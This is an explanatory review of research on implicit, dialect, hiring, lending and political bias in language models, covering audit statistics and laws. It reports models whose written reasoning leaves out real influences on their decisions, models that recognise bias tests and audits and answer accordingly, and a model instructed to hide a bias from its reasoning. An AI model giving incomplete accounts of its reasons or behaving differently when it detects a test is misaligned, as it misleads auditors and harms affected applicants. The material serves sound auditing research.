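In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap without using dialect. They first gave GPT-4 three standard tests of bias, and it did well on all of them. On questions that could be answered only by relying on a stereotype, for example, 98% of the time it correctly replied that it lacked the information.

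They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can with two keys. Many people are quicker when men's names share a key with words about careers rather than words about family. Bai and colleagues could not time the models in the same way, so they gave each model a list of words from two categories in random order and told it to write one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, next to each word.

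The score is the share of words in one category that the model matched with the stereotypical name, plus the same share for the other category, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. In one reply, GPT-4 wrote "boy" next to five of seven sciences and "girl" next to five of seven arts subjects, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43. In another, it wrote "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, for the maximum score of 1.

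Bai and colleagues ran the test on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed a bias for 19 of the 21, all except the two involving Asian and Hispanic names. The larger models tended to be more biased, as in the dialect study.

Each association also had a matching decision task. In one, GPT-4 made up profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to assign the wedding workshop to Julia, yet it overwhelmingly rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people. Across the eight models, decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The published test statistics imply an average bias of about 0.22 standard deviations for decisions, compared with 0.42 for word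 associations. The models refused about 20% of the decision tasks but none of the word lists, which suggests that safety training had not led them to treat the lists as sensitive.

### Newer models and reasoning

Apsel and Jones (*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026) repeated the word test on models released up to mid-2025, using the 15 stereotypes that had shown the most consistent bias. They ran each test with and without the model reasoning before it answered.

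| Model family | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| Average | 0.488 | 0.299 |

Without reasoning, the bias was still large in all four families. Reasoning reduced it by about 69% for both GPT and Claude but made no significant difference for Gemini or Llama. The GPT figures come from two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of that drop. Llama had no built-in reasoning, so the researchers told it to think step by step.

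Apsel and Jones found that reasoning did not similarly weaken associations for neutral words, such as "restore" and "cause", that usually appear near positive or negative ones. A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps GPT and Claude detect that a question involves a stereotype, and their training then discourages the stereotypical answer. But Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found biased associations in all ten models they tested and no significant reduction from reasoning, so the benefit may depend on the model.

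The length of a model's reasoning can be used to measure bias. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) used it in place of the reaction times in the human test. They gave a model a rule, such as sorting men under "career" and women under "family", and asked it to sort a single name. In half of the trials, the rule went against the stereotype. The rule made the correct answer obvious in every trial, so they compared how many tokens of reasoning the model wrote before answering.

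The researchers ran ten such tests on five models. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote 53% more reasoning on average when the rule went against the usual association, and the difference was significant in nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 showed a smaller effect in eight. The open models gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B mostly followed the same pattern. In the tests on race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead wrote more when the rule matched the stereotype.

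Claude's reasoning also mentioned "IAT", the abbreviation for the human test, 1,672 times, compared with seven times for DeepSeek-R1. If a model recognises a test, its answers may not show how it behaves elsewhere. But recognition doesn't seem to explain the length of Claude's reasoning, because Claude mentioned the test more often under the rules where its reasoning was shorter.

Claude refused 21% of requests, mostly when the rule matched the stereotype. But 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule contradicted the stereotype, for example by pairing Black names with pleasant words. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main results because refusals are longer than ordinary answers.

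All five models also wrote longer answers when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. The method therefore measures how strongly a model associates words, whether or not they concern people. A longer answer is also not in itself unfair to anyone, since the model usually sorted the name as instructed.

### Dialect in later models

Two studies from June 2026 again examined dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate the tweets in the same 2,019 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5 for 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

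When the models rated one tweet at a time, they favoured Standard American English on nearly every trait, but most differences were small or moderate. The gap was about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations for "articulation" and below 0.2 for "determination". The differences grew when the models saw both versions of a tweet together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average gap rose by about half, and the gaps were large for every trait except determination. Asking a model to rank job applicants is closer to this side-by-side comparison, so a test that shows the model one text at a time may underestimate the bias.

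Naming the dialects in the prompt often widened the gaps, at least when the tweets appeared together. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' earlier finding that models are more positive when race is explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about Black people without showing a tweet, whereas here the model was judging tweets. A model can describe a group favorably and still give a low rating to a text labeled as being in that group's dialect.

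The researchers also fine-tuned Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This narrowed the gap for some traits but widened it for others. The fine-tuning was also less reliable when the tweets appeared side by side.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, studied how a model responds to the user rather than how it assesses a writer. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B to complete more than 2,000 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others the user stated no identity but wrote the request in African American English or Singlish, the English of Singapore.

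Users who said they were Black were refused more often, and the answers they received were less like the original Wikipedia text. Users who wrote in dialect were almost never refused, and their answers were closer to Wikipedia than those given to users of Standard American English. The answers to dialect users were also more negative in tone, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training makes models react to explicit words such as "Black" but not to the same information conveyed by dialect. However, they wrote the requests themselves, and one began with "Yo", so the models may have reacted to a casual tone as much as to a dialect.

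It is hard to tell whether dialect bias has shrunk since GPT-4. Kondapally and colleagues used ratings that can't be converted into the earlier scores, and all three models they tested came out in 2024. The word test allows a better comparison over time. On that test, the bias had clearly shrunk by 2025 only for GPT and Claude with reasoning switched on.

### What the tests measure

Hofmann and colleagues believe that training has hidden the models' prejudice without removing it. The web contains open racism and mockery of African American English, and a model learns from both. Developers know about the open racism, so they filter the data and reward polite answers about race. But commonly used human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of African American English the same as other speakers. Later training may even increase the prejudice, since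 Haq and Saldías cite research in which reward models often scored texts in African American English lower than other texts.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of this training more cleanly by comparing the base version of Llama 3 70B with the chatbot that Meta made from it. When the researchers asked directly whether "black" goes with guilt, weapons or negative words, the base model agreed 49.6% of the time and the chatbot 8.1%. When they asked the models to match the words instead, the base model chose "black" for the negative ones 64.1% of the time and the chatbot 91.4%. An unbiased model would have done so about half the time.

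To find out why, the researchers examined the internal activity of the smaller Llama 3 8B. In the matching task, the chatbot represented "black" mainly as a colour, while the base model represented it about equally as a colour and a race. When the researchers replaced the chatbot's activity for "black" and "white" with activity from a prompt that was clearly about race, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. They concluded that the chatbot's safeguards aren't triggered because it doesn't represent the question as being about race.

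GPT-4's perfect score for "white" and "black" is weak evidence of racism by itself, because a chatbot may link "black" with bad things through phrases like "a black mood" and not through any association with Black people. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colours, the 70B chatbot gave the negative words to the Black name only 38.5% of the time, which is less than chance. This objection doesn't apply to the test with the names Ben and Julia, or to a tweet that never mentions a colour.

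For the dialect results, sceptics can point to other causes. African American English is rare in training data, and a model may judge any unfamiliar text harshly. It may also take the dialect for bad grammar, or react to informal writing in general. Hofmann and colleagues tested some of these ideas on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, using the same measure of stereotype strength:

| Text compared with Standard American English | Stereotype strength |
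|---|---|
| Stories in African American English | 0.029 |
| The same stories in Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| The same stories in Indian English | 0.006 |
| Tweets in African American English | 0.097 |
| Standard tweets with random errors | 0.048 |

Rarity is a poor explanation for these stereotypes. The models were much worse at predicting tweets with random errors than tweets in African American English, but associated the ones with errors less with the stereotypes. Larger models were also better at predicting the dialect and had stronger stereotypes about it. Errors may explain more of the effect, because random mistakes produced about half the effect of the dialect. The researchers reply that some of those mistakes, such as a missing "is", match features of African American English. "She be drinking", which uses a feature of the dialect, had a clear effect, while "he am going", an error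 that doesn't occur in the dialect, had none.

The informality of the tweets is harder to rule out. Some of the translations replaced slang as well as grammar, so the standard versions also sounded more formal. In the test with unrelated tweets, both groups wrote informally and the stereotypes still appeared, though those tweets also differed in subject. Informality may matter more in the later study, where some of the largest gaps were for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication. A model could rate a formal sentence as more articulate without stereotyping the person who wrote it. A useful control would be a third version of each tweet, in informal English without the dialect's features. Nobody has run the full set of controls on GPT-4 or any newer model.

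Critics also doubt that word associations predict what a model will do. Psychology researchers have argued for years over a similar question, whether the human test measures personal attitudes or only which ideas often occur together. The available evidence on language models suggests some link. Bai and colleagues found that models' associations correlated with their decisions, and Jia and colleagues found that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical tasks. But Bai and colleagues wrote their decision tasks to match the word lists, so part of the correlation may come from the similarity of the tests. For example, deciding who should lead a wedding workshop, with no information about either person's experience, is similar to matching "Julia" with "wedding".

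## Race and gender in hiring and lending decisions

Bai and colleagues' workshop task gave GPT-4 no information about Julia's and Ben's abilities. A job or loan application contains much more information, such as work history or income, and most applicants would get the same answer under any name. A racial or gender bias therefore tends to show only in borderline applications. To find it, auditors run paired tests and count how often the decision changes.

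### Counting flipped decisions

Suppose an auditor gives a model 1,000 loan applications, each in one version with a man's name and another with a woman's. The model gives both versions the same answer in 910 pairs. It approves only the woman in 60 pairs and only the man in 30. If the name made no difference, flips in the two directions would be about equally common. McNemar's test compares the two counts, b and c:

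z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (60 − 30) / √90 ≈ 3.2 standard errors

Chance alone would produce a result this large only about 0.16% of the time, even though the approval rates differ by just three points (for example, 53% for women and 50% for men). If the auditor had compared 1,000 women with 1,000 different men, the same three-point gap would have been only 1.3 standard errors, because differences between the applicants would have added noise.

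But the result is no longer significant if gender was one of 60 features that the auditor tested, because the Bonferroni correction then requires about 3.3 standard errors. With the same flip rates, the auditor would have needed roughly 1,120 pairs to reach that threshold.

The test can also miss a bias that works in both directions. If a model favours women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs, the flips may cancel out in the total.

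### Searching for biases that models don't mention

A paired test requires the auditor to choose a feature to change. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that choice. Their program looks for *unverbalized biases*, features that affect a model's decisions but that it rarely cites in its written reasoning. They tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

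The program first sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, but not the tested model's decisions, and proposes features that might affect those decisions. It also writes instructions for adding each feature to an application and for removing it. The program uses these instructions to produce pairs of applications, and another language model checks whether the two versions differ in any other way. This check eliminated 42% of the proposed features.

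The tested model then decides on the original applications and explains its reasoning. The program drops any feature that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers. It tests the remaining features on about 200 applications and doubles the number at each stage. At every stage, it applies McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction and drops any feature that the model cites in more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

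Testing repeatedly as data arrive makes false alarms more likely, so the program sets a stricter threshold early on. With 60 features, a result would need to reach about 3.3 standard errors after all the applications had been used, but 3.3 / √0.25, or about 6.7, after only a quarter of them. The program also stops testing features that have less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Together, these rules require about a third less testing than running every feature on every application.

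| Task | What the models favoured without usually citing it | Models | Effect on acceptance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 of 7 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Names associated with Black Americans | 5 of 7 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Ability to speak Spanish | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Proficiency in English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
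| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 of 7 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 of 7 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

The program found the preferences for Spanish, good English and formal writing without anyone suggesting them. Some of these may be defensible, since a bank might want to know that an applicant understands the contract, but a preference for formal English could also disadvantage people who write in a dialect. The job description didn't mention Spanish, and a follow-up test suggested that the preference for it involved ethnicity or culture and not just knowing a second language.

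About a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which is odd for results that passed such a strict test. The intervals may ignore the pairing, which would make them much too wide. The results were fairly stable in a separate check, in which Arcuschin and colleagues ran the loan task five times on Gemma 3 12B. They found a gender bias in all five runs and a preference for good English in four, and no runs gave contradictory results.

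The researchers tested how many biases the program would miss by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise each of 20 features. The system prompt told the model to hide the bias from its reasoning in 40 cases and to state it openly in another 40. The program found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, got the direction right each time, and correctly dropped all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because it wrongly counted ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the feature.

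This is a good result, but the biases came from written instructions, not training. A model instructed to favour one group may do so much more strongly than a model with a trained bias of three points. The test therefore provides little evidence of how many weak trained biases the program misses.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, reasoning that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither answer cited religion as a factor. Across all pairs where changing the religion flipped Claude's decision, it cited religion in only 12.4%.

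Even honest reasoning would not cite religion every time, so that percentage is less damning than it looks. In the invented example with 60 flips one way and 30 the other, random variation might account for 30 flips in each direction. Gender would then have decided only the remaining 30 of the 90, so an honest model would cite it in about a third of the flipped pairs. If the flips were more evenly balanced, that share would fall below the program's 30% limit. The program could then report an unmentioned bias even though the model had cited gender whenever it affected the decision.

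By the same calculation, the published effect and p-value for Claude imply about 350 flipped decisions, with roughly 93 more in favour of minority religions than against them. If the rest were random, religion decided about 26% of the flips, and Claude cited it in less than half that many. Its reasoning left out a real influence, but less often than the 12.4% alone suggests.

Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about demographics much more often than the other models. It mentioned one racial feature in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. On university applications, it sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour because it "adds diversity value". On loan applications, it mentioned the applicant's background but dismissed it as irrelevant. The program counts both as mentions, so it reported no unmentioned biases for Grok in admissions, though Grok may still have treated applicants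 unequally.

Training a model to reason at length did not make its explanations more complete. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without that training. On loan applications, the program dropped 97.0% and 97.2% of features, respectively, because the models had mentioned them, and it found the same number of unmentioned biases in each model.

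An auditor can't determine whether a model is biased just by checking whether its reasoning mentions race. A mention is a reason to investigate further, and a paired test can show whether changing the applicant's race changes the decision. This matters for employers too, because a rejected applicant who asks for an explanation may receive one that sounds reasonable but would have been different if the applicant had another name.

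### Biases that return in realistic prompts

The job applications in that study came from an earlier paper, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks themselves chose which features to test. They began with simple prompts that contained a résumé and an instruction not to discriminate. In four open models, the interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by about two percentage points or less.

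The researchers then added a real company's name and location, along with a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. The gender results followed a similar pattern, with smaller gaps in favour of women.

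Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases in Meta's description about valuing people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minority candidates, but the gaps remained about the same. The added details may instead have affected the gaps by changing how many candidates were near the borderline. A model that interviews nearly everyone can't favour any group by much, so a simple test with a high acceptance rate could hide a bias.

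Removing names from the résumés would not solve the problem. In another test, the researchers left the candidates anonymous but listed membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

The researchers also searched the models' reasoning for mentions of race or gender and asked GPT-4o to do the same. Neither search found any in the conditions where the decisions were biased. The researchers looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

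Since written instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks edited the internal activity of the open models. They ran each model on invented scenarios that differed only in the race of the person described, and averaged the model's activity for each group. The difference between the two averages gave a direction in the model's internal activity that was associated with race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. During the hiring test, they moved the model's activity to the midpoint between the groups:

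v′ = v − (v · u − m)u

Here v is the model's activity at one point in the calculation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and m is the midpoint. The product v · u measures how far the activity lies along that direction. If the averages for the two groups are 2 and 6, the edit sets every candidate's value to 4 and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. The researchers applied this edit in every layer of the model and for every token.

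The edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked on the résumés that revealed race only through a college. This is good evidence that those decisions depended on race, because the researchers had found the direction using scenarios unrelated to colleges. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. An employer that rents a model such as GPT-4o cannot make this edit because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

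### Why the direction differs between studies

Both of these studies found that models favoured women and minority candidates. In the experiments on dialect, by contrast, models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. Other studies of decisions and advice also disagree about which groups models favour.

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about people with different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 models decide whether to call back candidates for real entry-level jobs, using 24,024 pairs of candidates that differed only in whether the name was Black or White. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, changed the names and pronouns in applications for teaching jobs. In a study published in January 2026 by the Manhattan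 Institute, a think tank, David Rozado compared judgements of single résumés with choices between a man and a woman. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage.

| Study | What the models did | Whom they favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Salinas and colleagues | Gave advice about named people | White people and men |
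| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Decided on one candidate at a time | White candidates by 2.1 points, men by 1.9 |
| Gao and colleagues, models from 2024 to 2026 | The same | Nobody, or Black candidates by up to 3.0 points and women by up to 5.8 |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rated applicants for teaching jobs | Women and minorities, slightly |
| Karvonen and Marks | Decided on one candidate at a time, with company details | Black candidates and women, by up to 12 points |
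| Arcuschin and colleagues | Decided on job, loan and university applications | Women and minorities, by up to 6 points |
| Manhattan Institute | Chose between two résumés, or judged one | Women when choosing, almost nobody when judging one |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rated and ranked applicants | No significant difference in 36 planned comparisons |

Later training plausibly explains some of these differences. Developers have tried to stop chatbots from discriminating against minorities, and Knowledge at Wharton, describing the study of teaching applications, suggests that developers may have overcorrected. The results of Gao and colleagues fit this explanation, but GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023 that they tested, so their results can't show that other models of that time shared its bias.

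The task also matters, because a decision about a named job applicant resembles the examples of discrimination that developers probably train against, while a request for advice or a judgement of someone's dialect may not.

Comparing candidates can produce different results from judging them one at a time, as the Manhattan Institute study found for gender. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models' preference for the first candidate listed was as large as any demographic effect they measured. If an audit always listed women first, this preference could look like gender bias. The models also almost always detected obvious audits, declaring a tie when two applications differed only in race or only in a hobby. A tie in such a test may show only that the model detected what the auditor had changed.

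Even within one task, the measure an auditor chooses can change the result. In *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, Botelho and Wang (2026) asked GPT to evaluate identical startup pitches with different founders' names. Across 26,000 evaluations, GPT ranked founders from underrepresented groups last less often but did not choose them as winners more often. Suppose a founder competes against four others and has a 20% chance of each rank. If half of the last places become fourth places, the founder's average rank improves from 3.0 to 2.9, but the chance of winning is still 20%. An audit of average ranks would record a small advantage that doesn't bring the founder any more money.

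A second experiment tested GPT as a reviewer of human judgements. *AI評估表面公正實則不公平 研究揭露大型語言模型潛藏偏見* (何, 2026) reports that GPT raised a low score substantially when the human's explanation contained an open stereotype, but much less when it presented the bias as a business concern. The researchers call this "symbolic compliance" because GPT avoids the appearance of discrimination without making the outcome fairer.

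### An audit result that expired

Even a careful audit describes only the model it tested. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran an audit in September 2025 and repeated it in September and October 2026 to see how long its results would hold. Models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic decided whether to invest in a startup and how much. The founder's name and university varied while the pitch stayed the same. The two rounds used 248,400 requests in all.

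The largest bias concerned education. In all 16 runs of the main test, founders from Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua received more money than founders from three less prestigious universities. This preference isn't necessarily unfair, but it was large and common enough to show whether an audit result lasts.

Only one of the four models from 2025, a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way a year later. Its preference for elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, or from about €17,000 to €13,000 per founder. In 2025, founders with French names had received 0.30 standard deviations more than those with White American names, but a year later that advantage had disappeared.

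The evidence for these changes is limited because each run's 5,400 answers covered only 36 names. Asking about one French name repeatedly doesn't show how the model treats other French names, so Facchini treated the names as the independent units. A joint test of nine effects found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005), but none of the nine changes was individually significant after correction. A repeat five weeks later found no significant further change. Facchini had no record from 2025 of which model had answered, so the results show that behaviour under the same model name changed, but not whether OpenAI had replaced the model or only changed how it ran.

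The successor models had the same kind of bias in different forms. In 2025, DeepSeek's model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor did so 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the difference in amount between the two groups fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported a large improvement.

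Customers may not learn about such changes in time. Facchini found that the providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and that no contract guaranteed a stable model. Mistral and OpenAI each gave three months' notice for a model in the study instead of the six months in their policies. OpenAI's policy allows exceptions for safety or compliance, but the company gave no reason for the shorter notice. In October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced the switch in its changelog.

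An employer can record the model name the provider reports with each answer and repeat the audit when the name changes. This would not catch a change to the model if the name stayed the same, though the log-probability test by Chauvin and colleagues might.

### Audit laws and what their tests can catch

New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers since July 2023 to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring. Each audit is valid for up to a year. Auditors must report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule in federal guidance, a ratio below 0.8 may be evidence of discrimination if the difference is also statistically significant.

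The ratio of selection rates is a crude test for the biases in these studies, because the same percentage-point gap can pass or fail depending on the share of applicants selected. If a model selects 50% of men and 53% of women, the ratio is 0.94, which is above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Even a 12-point gap, the largest that Karvonen and Marks found, would pass with a ratio of 0.81 if the rates were 50% and 62%. But if a more selective model chose 10% of men and 13% of women, the three-point gap would fail with a ratio of 0.77.

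The ratio also compares real applicants, whose qualifications may differ. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% and 53%, an audit would need about 4,350 applicants from each group. In the study of teaching applications, the ratios showed some disparities but were too imprecise to support firm conclusions. Changing the names in the same applications gave clearer results. But because the ratio describes who gets selected, it can reveal that a tool rejects one group because of a feature that nobody thought to vary.

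An audit of hiring decisions can miss racial disparities if it averages results across positions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics had screened all the applicants between 2018 and 2022, using software that scored them on how they played online games. The software was not a language model and never saw applicants' names. Across all positions, it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data failed the four-fifths test for Black applicants, even after correction for the number of tests. More than a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to these positions.

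Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, quotes co-author Sarah Bana's example of a tool that favours a group for warehouse jobs and rejects it for finance jobs. Suppose the tool selects 70% of Black applicants for the warehouse job and 30% for the finance job, and 50% of White applicants for each. If each group applies in equal numbers for the two jobs, the tool selects 50% of both groups overall, and the ratio of Black to White selection rates is 1. For the finance job alone, the ratio is 0.6.

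Local Law 144 does not reliably prevent this problem. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance does not distinguish between ratios for each position and ratios for all positions combined, and that it describes audits using data from several employers. They also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers can decide whether it applies to them. Their own findings are limited by missing data, since about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. According to Stanford (2026), the researchers do not yet know why the tools were biased.

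The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems for recruitment and for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and it requires providers to assess these systems before selling them and monitor them afterwards. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The Act doesn't list investment in startups as high-risk.

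Continued monitoring could catch a bias that appears after the first assessment, which an annual audit in New York might miss for months. But Facchini points out that the Act seems to set no notice period for changes to a model that another company supplies. The company selling a hiring tool may therefore have to monitor a model without knowing when it has changed. Neither a good ratio nor a completed assessment rules out the biases that paired tests have found. An auditor looking for those biases would have to run the tests on the employer's real prompts, including its company description and selection rules.

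Both laws cover only certain uses. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 make everyday choices while playing people of different races, genders and political views. They found 506 situations in which the choices differed between groups, including ordering lunch and caring for a feverish child. Because they searched for such differences and rewrote scenarios that showed none, the count doesn't measure how common the differences are. But the results show that an AI agent acting for a user could rely on a stereotype in decisions that neither law requires anyone to audit.

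## Political slant in American chatbots

An auditor looking for political slant has no reference that everyone will accept, because people disagree about what a chatbot should write about abortion, taxes or immigration. There is much more agreement about some other biases. Most people would agree, for example, that an applicant's religion shouldn't decide a loan. The choice of reference also matters commercially, because the US government has required the language models it buys to be politically neutral since 2025. Some of the companies that make these models publish their own measurements of neutrality.

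### Four ways to measure slant

The simplest method is to give a chatbot a political questionnaire written for people. Researchers at Brookings, a think tank, used several, including a 16-question quiz that places people on a scale from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The scores are easy to compare, but using them to measure slant means treating the middle of the scale as neutral and assuming that a forced choice predicts what a model will write when a user asks for an explanation. The Brookings researchers acknowledged that such tests oversimplify political beliefs and can't capture long conversations. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond partisan leaning* that ready-made ideological categories may influence the answers.

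An auditor can instead use paired requests that differ only in political side, such as one for an essay supporting the Democrats' health policy and another for an essay supporting the Republicans'. This method assumes that both requests deserve equally good answers. That is reasonable for persuasive essays but less so when the facts favour one side, because a model that won't invent evidence will write a weaker answer for the other. The method can also miss the slant of a model that writes two equally good essays but recommends the same party's policy whenever a user asks for its opinion.

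Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford took another approach, asking a representative sample of 10,000 Americans whether models' answers seemed slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. This method judges slant by public opinion, so an accurate answer could count as slanted if enough people disliked it.

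Finally, a person or another model can score open-ended answers against a written set of criteria. This method comes closest to how people ordinarily use chatbots, but the result depends on who wrote the criteria and who applies them.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) shows that two measures can rank the same model very differently. Anthropic gave six models paired requests and scored their answers in two ways. The even-handedness score is the share of pairs in which the two answers were about equally helpful, detailed and well supported. The other score is the share of answers that acknowledged the other side's arguments.

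| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | Its own |

Gemini ranked first for even-handedness but in the bottom two for acknowledging opposing views, while Llama ranked last for even-handedness but fourth for acknowledgment. A model that writes a forceful, one-sided essay for each side can get full marks for even-handedness and none for acknowledging the other side. Whether that model is neutral depends on whether neutrality means helping both sides equally or showing every user both sides.

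### The companies' own tests

Anthropic's test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, including essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs passed. The average score in the table is 89.5%, and two graders that each passed 89.5% of pairs at random would agree on

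0.895² + 0.105² ≈ 81%

of them. The graders differed most about Llama. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely observed that the issue was complex, while Claude failed such pairs. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on how Claude interpreted the grading instructions.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of system prompts from those of training. Claude had a system prompt that instructed it to avoid unsolicited political opinions and represent several perspectives, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic has found that these instructions can make a substantial difference, so the gap between Claude's 95% and GPT-5's 89% doesn't show which company's training produced less slant. Testing Claude without its system prompt would help isolate the effect of training. Anthropic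 also trains Claude to be even-handed, using reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a written list of traits. One trait is answering questions in a way that wouldn't identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The company wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was about 30% less biased. Even the reference answers that OpenAI created to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

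OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. That is a share of all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be a tenth of the political ones. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

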